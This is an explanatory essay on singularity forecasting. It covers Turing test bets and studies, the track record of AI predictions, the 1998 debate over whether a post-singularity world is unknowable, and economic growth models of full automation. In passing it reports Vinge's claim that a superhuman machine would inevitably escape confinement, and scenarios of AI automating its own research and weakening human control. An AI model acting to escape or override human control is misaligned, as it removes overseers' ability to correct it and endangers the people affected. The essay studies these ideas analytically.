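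The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a much easier test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Better evidence came from Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online game in which players judged GPT-4 to be human 49.7% of the time and real people to be human 66% of the time. Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a design closer to Turing's, in which each participant talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person.

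| System | How often participants chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

The researchers call this the first empirical evidence that a machine can pass a standard three-party test. It is a real result, from a preregistered study with two separate groups of participants. But participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, and if they couldn't tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time. They could tell the two apart to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion, presumably because the persona matched their idea of how people chat better than the people did.

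That fits what players said in 2023, when they relied mostly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. It also explains how GPT-4o could do slightly worse than a program from the 1960s, since without a persona it writes like an assistant and people recognize it at once. A judge in the Kapor bet will have two hours with each candidate instead of five minutes shared between two, and will probably know a good deal about language models. Jones and Bergen found that people were better at spotting the models if they knew more about them or had played more games.

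Passing the Turing test would also mean less than Kurzweil supposed in 2002. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a recent *Science* article on evaluating AI begins with the observation that researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Hiding its mistakes for two hours would show that a machine can do a great deal, but not the full range of human intellectual work. For example, GPT-6 still fails some of the debugging tasks that OpenAI's researchers have, and a judge is unlikely to set one of those in a chat.

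### How good are AI forecasts in general?

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala sorted many people's statements about AI into types. Some give a date. Others are conditional, such as Hanson's prediction that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Some are plans, meaning claims that a particular method will work if tried, and some are claims about obstacles. Kurzweil's argument combines a date with a plan to reverse-engineer the brain.

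Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates differed considerably, and the most common were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier dates that had already failed. Part of this often-repeated finding was mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that seemed to do so described how each person had arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

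It is still suspicious that so many forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Selective publication may also contribute to the pattern. Someone who expects AI in three hundred years has little reason to publish a date, so published predictions will include too many early ones.

Critics also accuse forecasters of choosing dates they can hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology at about the time they turned seventy. Kurzweil is the obvious target because he will be 81 in 2029 and has often said he hopes medicine will let him live indefinitely.

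The charge fits the others less well. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of his window, and Moravec will be over 90 in 2040. The charge also fails as a general rule for AI predictions. If people fitted the date to their own lives, young forecasters would predict much longer delays than old ones. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this in their data, and AI Impacts later found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the predicted delay. Wishful thinking may still influence individuals.

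In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI research, and Kurzweil's 1999 book. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. The second finding favours Moravec and Kurzweil over Vinge, who did no calculation of his own. But the advantage is limited because somebody still has to choose the model, and Armstrong had pointed out that for unprecedented events this choice also depends on expert judgement.

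Some critics compare the singularity with religious prophecy, since it promises a transformed world, and possibly immortality, at an approaching date. Vinge took the comparison seriously. In 1998 he said he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that satisfied some inner need. He also warned that claiming an event is both good and inevitable has helped many ideologies spread, whether or not they were true. But he added that such a claim is sometimes true, and that people should check their scenarios against events as they unfold.

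That is the right answer, I think most forecasters would agree, as far as motives go.

A forecaster's hopes are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it false. How forecasters treat their own dates is more revealing. Vinge gave a range of dates, said what would count against his prediction, and stuck to both. Kurzweil has also kept his dates, but he grades his own predictions generously and has changed what he predicts for 2045.

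### What forecasters expect now

The economist John Quiggin makes a related complaint in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He went back to his 2005 review of Kurzweil and found that the book already contained nearly all the claims people are making today. He jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. This fairly describes the field as a whole, but Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 was 30 years away when he chose it and is now three years away.

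Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, give an 85% chance that a machine will pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 (question by Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). They also give a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040.

A third question is when a machine will first pass a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges. The estimate on Metaculus (2022) is May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as it usually does on the site, the forecast implies a 25% chance that no machine will pass by October 2033. That is hard to reconcile with an 85% chance of winning the bet by the end of 2029, unless forecasters expect Kapor's judges to be easier to fool. People also choose whether to answer such questions, so those who do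 may be more interested in AI, and more hopeful about it, than other informed people.

Other forecasts concern different events. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor by the end of 2028, which might happen before or after a machine passes for human in a two-hour chat. Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI is 2040. A person could accept all of these forecasts, expecting a machine to pass for human in 2029 and AI to transform the economy more than a decade later.

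## Why would a singularity make existing models of society fail?

Even if we knew when AI will match people, we would know little about how anyone will live afterwards. Vinge doubted that ordinary forecasts could reach past that date. In his NASA paper, he described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The magazine version from later that year has "our old models" instead of "our models", which leaves more room for new ones. Vinge doesn't name the models or explain what would go wrong with them in either version.

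### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat Vinge's phrase may mean any of these:

- The later world is unknowable. Nobody living before the singularity can say anything useful about what follows it.
- The later world is harder to know. Forecasts that cross the singularity will be worse than forecasts that crossed earlier upheavals, such as the Industrial Revolution, but some will still be better than guessing.
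- Particular models fail because particular assumptions stop being true. Models that don't depend on those assumptions go on working.

Vinge said things that support each version. In 1995 he told *Wired* that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he defended the milder view that events after the singularity would be less knowable than the results of past advances. In the same discussion he explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it can mark a point where a simple, smooth model fails and researchers need a more complicated one. For example, general relativity gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory doesn't apply there, and look for a better one.

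A single trustworthy prediction about the world after a singularity would refute the claim that it is unknowable. The claim that particular models would fail is easier to test, because anyone can read a model's assumptions today and ask which would still hold.

Vinge, who approached the subject as a novelist, wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to belong to a post-human era. He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every visible effect. These are real difficulties for fiction writers, who have to show what their characters want and how they spend their days. Forecasters often need to know much less. A planner, for example, may need to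 know only whether there will be enough electricity.

### Better minds, old data and slow institutions

The argument that the world after a singularity is unknowable starts from the premise that nobody can foresee all the choices of a much more intelligent machine. Vinge thought people would be to such machines roughly what goldfish are to people. The argument is sound about decisions, but it doesn't show that nobody can predict their results or the many things that don't depend on them.

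Another reason is that social scientists use records of what people have done to estimate how people respond to prices, taxes and threats. A model of saving describes people who expect to grow old, and a model of nuclear deterrence describes leaders who fear death. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and no records exist of how such minds save or bargain.

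In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a narrower form of this problem. He argued that a relationship estimated under one government policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. He proposed modelling people's goals and constraints and working out their behaviour from those. The same approach would help with machines if forecasters knew the machines' goals.

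Yudkowsky took the argument much further in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought it was a mistake to ask how the singularity would change our world, because people who ask this keep their usual assumptions and alter one thing. Those assumptions describe what people have observed, which depends on evolution, everyday physics and the way human beings compete. He doubted that any of these would still apply. He asked, for instance, whether there would still be conflicting goals, scarce resources, or more than one agent. These are good questions, but he went on to answer most of them, and predicted with great confidence that human civilisation would not survive.

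Faster change could also make a model fail, even if the decision-makers stayed the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine a century of technical progress in ten years. People would still need about as long as before to pass laws, hold elections and agree treaties. Official statistics would also fall behind. American statisticians revised their official list of occupations in 2010 and again in 2018. If change ran ten times as fast, those eight years would bring 80 years of change, and using the old list would be like using one from 1938 in 2018, with no entry for computer programmers. Forecasters would be fitting models to categories that no longer described the work people did.

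Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the 1998 debate, suggested a social form of the same problem, which he called "social shear". Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people pushed ahead while others held back (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson answered that economies had always had more ideas than they could use, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. If he is right, a flood of new ideas would make this limit matter more, and a model built around slow adoption might become more accurate.

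### Which assumption breaks in a forecast of jobs?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment in hundreds of occupations ten years ahead. In outline, its forecasters do the following:

1. They estimate how many people will have or want jobs, using population forecasts and trends in how many people work.
2. They estimate the economy's total output, assuming full employment in the final year.
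3. They divide this output among industries, and use expected output per worker to find the number of jobs in each.
4. They divide each industry's jobs among occupations, starting from the present mix and adjusting it for changes such as new technology.

Suppose an industry employs a million people, including 60,000 accountants. A forecaster expects its output to rise by 20% over ten years and its output per worker by 10%, so it will need about 1.09 million people. If accountants fall from 6% of the workforce to 5%, there will be about 54,500 of them. If cheap software takes over nine-tenths of those jobs, the forecaster lowers the share to 0.5% and gets about 5,500 accountants. The method still works because the forecaster only has to correct one number.

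The assumption of full employment would fail. It implies that the other 49,000 people have found work somewhere, so the forecaster has to put them in other occupations. This was reasonable for farm machinery, because farm workers who lost their jobs eventually found others that machines could not do. But if AI can do the new jobs too, for less than it costs a person to live, employers have little reason to hire people for them. The forecaster can then no longer infer the number of jobs from the number of people who want work. The spreadsheet will still give a plausible total, without showing that the assumption has failed.

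Other parts of the forecast would hold up much better. Everyone who will be 30 in 2036 is already 20, so the population estimate is fairly safe unless there is a catastrophe. The failure doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since cheap human-level AI would be enough. It could therefore happen before Vinge's singularity, and even someone who thinks the world after the singularity would be quite predictable could expect the failure.

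### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A beginner can't foresee Deep Blue's moves, but a beginner who watches it play another beginner can be almost certain which of them will win. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, this comes to 99%. Suppose, on the other hand, that the spectator can guess each of the winner's moves with a 50% chance of being right. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. The better player's skill makes the moves hard to predict and the result easy to predict.

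The spectator can predict the winner only if they know what the players are trying to do, the rules stay the same, and the weaker player doesn't start with too large an advantage. In the variant where each side tries to lose all its pieces, a spectator who assumed the ordinary rules would predict the wrong winner, and even a very strong player can lose after giving up a queen. A superhuman machine might have goals that nobody has identified, and it might find moves in the real world that nobody had thought possible. It might also start with very little money or equipment, as Max More stressed in 1998. The chess example shows that a forecaster can predict an outcome despite a large gap in intelligence, but only if they understand the contest.

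Spectators can also predict some individual moves. When a player has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it as surely as a grandmaster can. Physical and mathematical limits might make some of the machines' actions predictable in the same way.

Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He was sure it would escape, though he could not say how. That is a prediction about how a much faster mind would behave, so he could not consistently have thought such minds wholly unpredictable.

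### The 1998 argument about the unknowable

Robin Hanson's commentators objected to unknowability more often than to anything else in Vinge's paper. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

Nick Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" covered three separate ideas: verticality, or extremely fast technical progress; superintelligence, or the creation of minds beyond the human level; and unpredictability, or a point past which people can forecast nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of Vinge's definition. That left it unclear whether there would have been no singularity, or Vinge would have been mistaken about its nature, if superintelligence arrived and progress became vertical but the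 world stayed predictable. Bostrom thought this was purely a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. That is a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible to get, not just that people lack it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could foresee the later effects of anything done now. This makes the belief useless as a guide, but not necessarily false. Vinge did want people to think about how best to start the singularity, so he was not acting on the belief himself.

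The philosopher David Roden (2011) drew a very different conclusion from a milder premise. He thought people might be able to understand posthumans in principle, but only once posthumans had begun to emerge. Since nobody can therefore judge posthuman life in advance, he argued that people who want to judge it have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming them. But curiosity is a weak reason to run an experiment that may be irreversible. Roden recognised that someone might refuse as a precaution, which seems the more natural response to not knowing.

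Uncertainty about details need not prevent action. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives the analogy of a nuclear bomb triggered by a random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but that is no reason to leave it alone. The analogy works because people already know what nuclear bombs do, so it applies to a world that is harder to know but not to one that is unknowable.

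Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with. He thought economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of independent agents predictable if many of them were competing, but he suspected there might not be many such agents.

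His most ambitious idea was the "track hypothesis". A superintelligence would have great power to make the world match its values, and its creators would choose those values unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built. Each set of values would lead to its own end state, and the world would settle into one of them. He did not expect greater intelligence to lead a superintelligence to replace its basic values with worthier ones. In principle, its only goal could be to make as many park benches as possible, though he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it that way.

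Even a correct list of a superintelligence's values would leave a good deal unknown. Bostrom pointed out that someone who knew it wanted to maximise pleasure might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do so, or imagine what living in the resulting world would feel like. The larger weakness today is his assumption that creators choose the values. Developers can't fully explain the systems they train, so they may not know which values they have produced. Forecasters can still use Bostrom's method, much like Lucas's, to identify what they need to find out.

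### Goldfish, insects and forced moves

Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison because he thought it assumed that minds form a single ladder, with each unable to understand anything much higher up. He took computer science and the study of language to suggest that the important difference is between systems that can represent almost any idea and those that can't. Goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, he saw little reason why someone couldn't explain a new kind of mind to them. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He added that groups already understand and manage things too complicated for any one member.

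Damien Sullivan, another participant, gave a present-day example of this. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and he said a chief executive's decisions depend on more prior work than one mind could do. In that sense, he thought superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago in the form of firms, which people hold together with language, money and law. If so, people have had some practice at predicting minds larger than their own. Economists can predict that a company will probably raise its prices when its costs go up, without following its internal discussions. But companies are made of people, and a person considers every large decision at some point, so this practice may not carry over to machines.

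Hanson's argument is more convincing about explanation than about forecasting. If a superhuman machine explained a plan, people might well understand it, but they would still not have predicted it. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this distinction in his own comment, noting that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable. Meteorologists, for example, know the physics of the atmosphere very well but can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

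Nielsen thought a useful prediction only had to give some futures a higher probability than others. For example, nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole. Nielsen proposed looking for limits that would apply to any machine, however clever, like the forced moves in the chess example. Einstein's theory of relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have shown that some problems have no efficient solution even on a quantum computer.

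We can infer little about society from such limits, as Nielsen recognised. He was not sure that anyone could forecast how political and economic institutions would develop, because that is already hard in the present world. So the most reliable predictions about the world after a singularity may be the least useful to someone deciding on a pension or a law.

Finney considered the comparison with insects instead of goldfish. He argued that insects don't understand anything, including people, so the fair question is whether their simple models of the world work as well on people as on everything else. They often do. A butterfly avoids people because it avoids all large animals, and this is the right response because some people do try to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about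 posthumans while missing almost everything about their inner lives.

This is a good answer to the claim that the later world is unknowable, but it isn't very comforting. Finney's examples are insects that did well, and many other species disappeared when people drained marshes and ploughed up meadows. People have also unintentionally made some insects' rules unreliable. Many flying insects keep level by turning their backs to the brightest light, which for millions of years was the sky. Near an electric lamp, the same rule sends them round in circles. The insect's model fails because one of its assumptions is no longer true, and the insect has no way to notice.

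### "The Will of God"

Hanson's harshest complaint was that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept many clever people from thinking seriously about the future past a certain point. He said some of Vinge's admirers even rebuked anyone who tried. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point where foresight suddenly ends. He noted that Vinge himself enjoyed imagining the later world, and asked him to rebuke those admirers.

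Hanson was repeating a warning from Anders Sandberg, which Damien Broderick also quoted. Sandberg had separated three ideas of the singularity: a leap into a wholly different kind of existence, the point at which an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow, and a date past which people can't predict much. He thought the leap was the most dangerous of the three, because discussions of it often ended with someone saying that nobody could predict anything afterwards. He compared this to believers who end an argument by saying, "It is the Will of God." He also feared that the idea made people feel helpless, as if the event were all-powerful and inevitable.

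In October 2000, a member of an online discussion wrote that most of his friends had already given up predicting their own lives, or what technology would be available even a year or two ahead. He was tempted to take this as a sign that the singularity had begun. Sandberg (2000) replied that they were giving up their own rationality. Unpredictability isn't enough to make something a singularity, since the stock market has been unpredictable for centuries.

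### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for unknowability. He now claimed only that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable, and he thought "this mild form" remained very credible. He still intuitively favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman creature might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its lower levels would sort through vast amounts of information, but the part that made the final decisions might be no deeper than a human mind.

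He also said that speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft. This answered Hanson's request fairly well, though he did not rebuke anyone.

Later in the discussion, Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge left everything else open, including what kind of world would follow. Hanson had hoped to focus the debate on a definite theory, but he gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

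The mild claim implies that the record of past forecasts will make people too confident about the next upheaval, but it gives no way to tell how much less knowable the later world would be. It also doesn't support the statement that models "must be discarded", since a model that has become less accurate may still be the best one available.

Three days after that message, Vinge explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". Another participant, Michael Lorrey, had argued that a horizon moves as people approach it. As technology made people more intelligent, they would see further, so they would never reach a point where the future became incomprehensible. Vinge agreed that it would look that way to someone who became superhuman. But he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and he doubted that the same "us" would still be there to see further.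 He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to call the child an improved embryo.

Vinge's later texts keep to the mild claim. In his 2005 talk, he wrote that whatever lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) asked whether people had learned anything more about the world after the singularity, and answered no, because that world's leading minds would be beyond us. He hoped people might know more about the years leading up to it.

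Yet in the same notes Vinge made a prediction about the world afterwards. He thought that superhuman minds should welcome the continued presence of ordinary people, because disasters can happen to anyone and people would make an "all-purpose backup". He had also come to see the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, as perhaps a better comparison than the rise of humans. It suggests that many kinds of new mind would appear rather than one, though Vinge wondered whether the first to arrive would block the rest.

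### Moravec's retired humans

Moravec and Kurzweil never accepted a limit of this kind. In *Robot*, Moravec described in some detail the society that would follow the human-level robots he predicted, starting from ordinary competition. Companies that replace their workers with robots can undercut those that don't, and companies that also replace their managers can undercut those that keep human managers. Eventually whole industries run without people. *Rise of the Robots* even describes companies with no human employees or investors, though people still write the laws that govern them.

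People would then live as comfortable pensioners. Moravec expected governments to tax the robot companies and distribute the money through existing public pensions. They could gradually lower the retirement age until it reached birth. Raising enough money would not be the difficult part. If automated industry produced ten times as much as the whole economy does now, a 10% tax would raise as much as everyone produces today.

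Making the companies pay is harder. Moravec wanted designers to build obedience to the law into the robots that ran the companies. He expected robots, and people who had turned themselves into machines, to spread through space and compete there without protection, while unmodified people kept the Earth. Vinge, who knew of the plan before the book came out, described it as a soft takeoff with "hardball competition" everywhere but Earth. He worried that some second- and third-rate superhumans might stay behind.

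Moravec kept two ordinary assumptions, that competition rewards lower costs and that voters can tax industry. The first might well survive, since it doesn't depend on human psychology. The second is less secure, because governments can tax companies now partly because companies need workers, customers and courts, and robot companies might need none of these. His scenario requires machines to keep obeying the law through many generations, each designing the next, and he gives little reason to expect this beyond the intention to build obedience in.

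Kurzweil went further. His 1999 book makes predictions for 2099, more than half a century after his singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected intelligence to spread outwards from the Earth and turn ordinary matter into computers. He agreed that people without enhanced minds would find the world after the singularity hard to follow. But he thought people could still reason about the singularity, just as they have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because physicists have tested general relativity many times outside black holes, but nobody has tested a theory of superhuman societies.

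### The exchange in *Futures*

In 2003 the dispute reached *Futures*, an academic journal for forecasters. Bostrom argued there that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting people within 50 years and that the consequences would be immense, so people should take the possibility seriously. Five commentators replied, and Bostrom quoted and answered them in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*.

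The sociologist Steve Fuller accepted the date but not the consequences. He accused Bostrom of assuming that elites drive history. In his view, what matters is "knowledge that is available to a critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people" who use it in ways that reinforce each other. He thought computers were distinctive because present-day machines were spreading to more and more people, who used them for profit, war, teaching or fun. He said he would take Bostrom more seriously if there were reason to think that ordinary middle-class people across the world would have superhuman computers.

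Bostrom answered that history can be shaped by people who are ahead of the rest, in the middle or behind. AI programs are easy to copy, so a great many could exist soon after the first. Even if only a few people controlled them, the programs might invent things that spread quickly, such as tiny machines that build other machines. He did not estimate how long it would take for a critical mass of people to have their own AIs.

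Fuller's objection is the most useful in the exchange because it makes the failure of social models depend on something people can measure. If he is right, a brilliant machine in one laboratory would leave most forecasts intact until many people were using it. Companies have since partly met his condition by offering chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, often free, though these systems are not superhuman in every area. Bostrom's reply also has merit, since a small group can change everyone's life with a weapon or a vaccine. But weapons and vaccines need factories and people willing to use them, so his reply depends heavily on machines that build other machines, which nobody has made in the form he described.

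Fuller also doubted that computers would solve new problems, rather than just solve familiar ones faster. Bostrom thought this objection overlooked his proposal, which was to copy the methods of the human brain. A machine built that way would be at least as good at solving new problems as people are.

Jerry Ravetz, another of the five, thought that the constant failures of computer systems should dispel any fantasies about ever-smarter machines. His argument resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". Bostrom replied that the brain works reliably despite unreliable parts, and that software modelled on it could tolerate errors in the same way. The others were less concerned with whether the event would be important. Ellen Jenkins doubted the date and thought people should have evidence of a threat before feeling threatened. Graham Molitor broadly agreed with Bostrom. Rakesh Kapoor feared that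 AI had no connection with moral values and would not help the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day.

### Do today's forecasters discard their models?

Several prominent forecasters now make some version of Vinge's claim, though rarely the strongest. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research. They considered their forecasts through the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because they expected AI's effects to start compounding in 2027. They compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go, but thought it was even further from any past case. They still wrote the story, with two endings, which suggests they thought the later world was harder to know but not unknowable.

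Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this claim about a particular economic model in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Economists usually expect workers who lose one kind of job to find another, which is the full-employment assumption. Amodei argued that AI may break this pattern because it is improving quickly at almost every kind of mental work at once, so people who moved to a similar job would find AI catching up there too. His company sells the technology and benefits when people believe it is powerful, but a forecaster can assess the argument without trusting him.

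In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for keeping existing models of society. They call AI "normal" because, in their view, it will change society through the same slow stages as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal despite their importance. Researchers find new methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can take decades.

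Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric factory. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones where mistakes can kill. They cite a hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed far worse in use than its developer had claimed and missed two-thirds of cases.

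They also warn against confusing how many people try a technology with how much they use it. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are probably too low now, but the distinction still matters for any forecast based on the number of users.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that most real tasks resemble chess, where machines could far surpass people. In forecasting elections, for example, they think that much of the error comes from chance and that skilled people are already close to the best possible result. If so, a much more intelligent machine would have only a small advantage, and the gap between human and machine intelligence that worried Vinge would matter less. Their argument is plausible for elections but much less so for designing drugs or writing software, where nobody knows how much better the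 best possible result is than what people have achieved.

They expect people to move into jobs controlling AI, which includes deciding what it should do and checking that it has done it. A forecaster who agrees can keep the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method and adjust the mix of occupations. The mixed evidence on young workers in jobs exposed to AI is compatible with both this view and Amodei's, because both allow for early losses in some occupations.

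The disagreement is about whether AI can also do the slow parts of adoption. In the electric factory, the motors could not redesign the building or retrain the staff. If AI systems could reorganise a company, supervise other AI systems and satisfy a regulator, adoption might no longer take decades, and people who had moved into supervision could lose those jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people and institutions can decide how much control to hand over, and that laws and liability give them reasons to keep it. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation. It could fail because AI turns out to be more capable than they expect, or because competing companies give up control they could have kept.

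## Can economic models describe a world where machines do all the work?

If AI can do the slow parts of adoption too, forecasters will need a model of an economy that employs hardly anyone. Economists who study long-run growth have been building such models for decades, so their field is a good test of Vinge's claim that our models must be discarded. We start with an ordinary forecast, in which people still do most of the work.

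### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. He then uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements in different parts of an economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu took his inputs from other people's studies:

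- AI could take over or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
- Companies would find this worth paying for within ten years in about 23% of those cases. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- Experiments with AI tools suggested savings of about 27% on labour. Since labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. His first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (April 2024), had 0.71% because he then put the cost saving at about 15.4%.

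Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method but questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his. The same theory can produce a gap that large because the inputs are multiplied together. Doubling each of the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the cost saving makes the estimate eight times as large.

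The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's list of four ways in which AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes the automation of new tasks and the help AI gives people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out tasks that don't exist yet and better machines for tasks that companies have already automated. It also leaves out AI speeding up research, the effect that Good and Vinge cared about most.

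The formula is accurate only for small changes, so it would fail under full automation. Suppose machines did every task at a tenth of the present cost. The share of tasks is 100% and the saving is 90%, so the formula gives a gain of 90%. But an economy that can make everything for a tenth of the cost can make ten times as much with the same resources, which is a gain of 900%. This is not a criticism of how Acemoglu used the formula, because he was forecasting one decade with limited automation. But it would be a mistake to quote his number against someone who expects machines to do everything.

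### Why growth would speed up

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do. He also expected that automation would not speed up productivity growth much. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are inconsistent (*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, 2017), and most growth models support this view.

In a standard model, output depends on labour and on capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with it. A builder with one driver gains little from a second excavator. If the excavators drive themselves, the second one is as useful as the first, and an economy with twice as much capital produces twice as much. Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build more machines. Aghion, Jones and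 Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write the growth rate as

*g* + *sA* − *δ*

where

- *A* is the yearly output from each unit of capital,
- *g* is the rate at which *A* improves,
- *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, and
- *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, people reinvest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and technology improves by 2% a year. The economy grows at 2 + 8 − 5 = 5%. After 35 years, a dollar of capital produces 80 cents a year, and growth is 13%. After 70 years, growth is 29%. Growth keeps rising but is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some date. That can happen if machines also do all the research, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find.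 The same condition determines whether progress accelerates or dies out in models of self-improving AI.

Aghion and colleagues think Vinge predicted a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. They seem right about Kurzweil but not about Vinge.

### The last tenth of the work

All of this assumes that machines can do every task. Suppose instead that making a table takes ten hours of human work, and machines learn to do nine of them but a person must still do the tenth. However fast and cheap the machines become, one worker can make at most ten times as many tables as before. If machines take over half of the remaining hour, the limit rises to twenty times. The limit disappears only when machines can do all the work. In Nordhaus's example, an aircraft's output per pilot doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one, and becomes infinite when it falls to zero.

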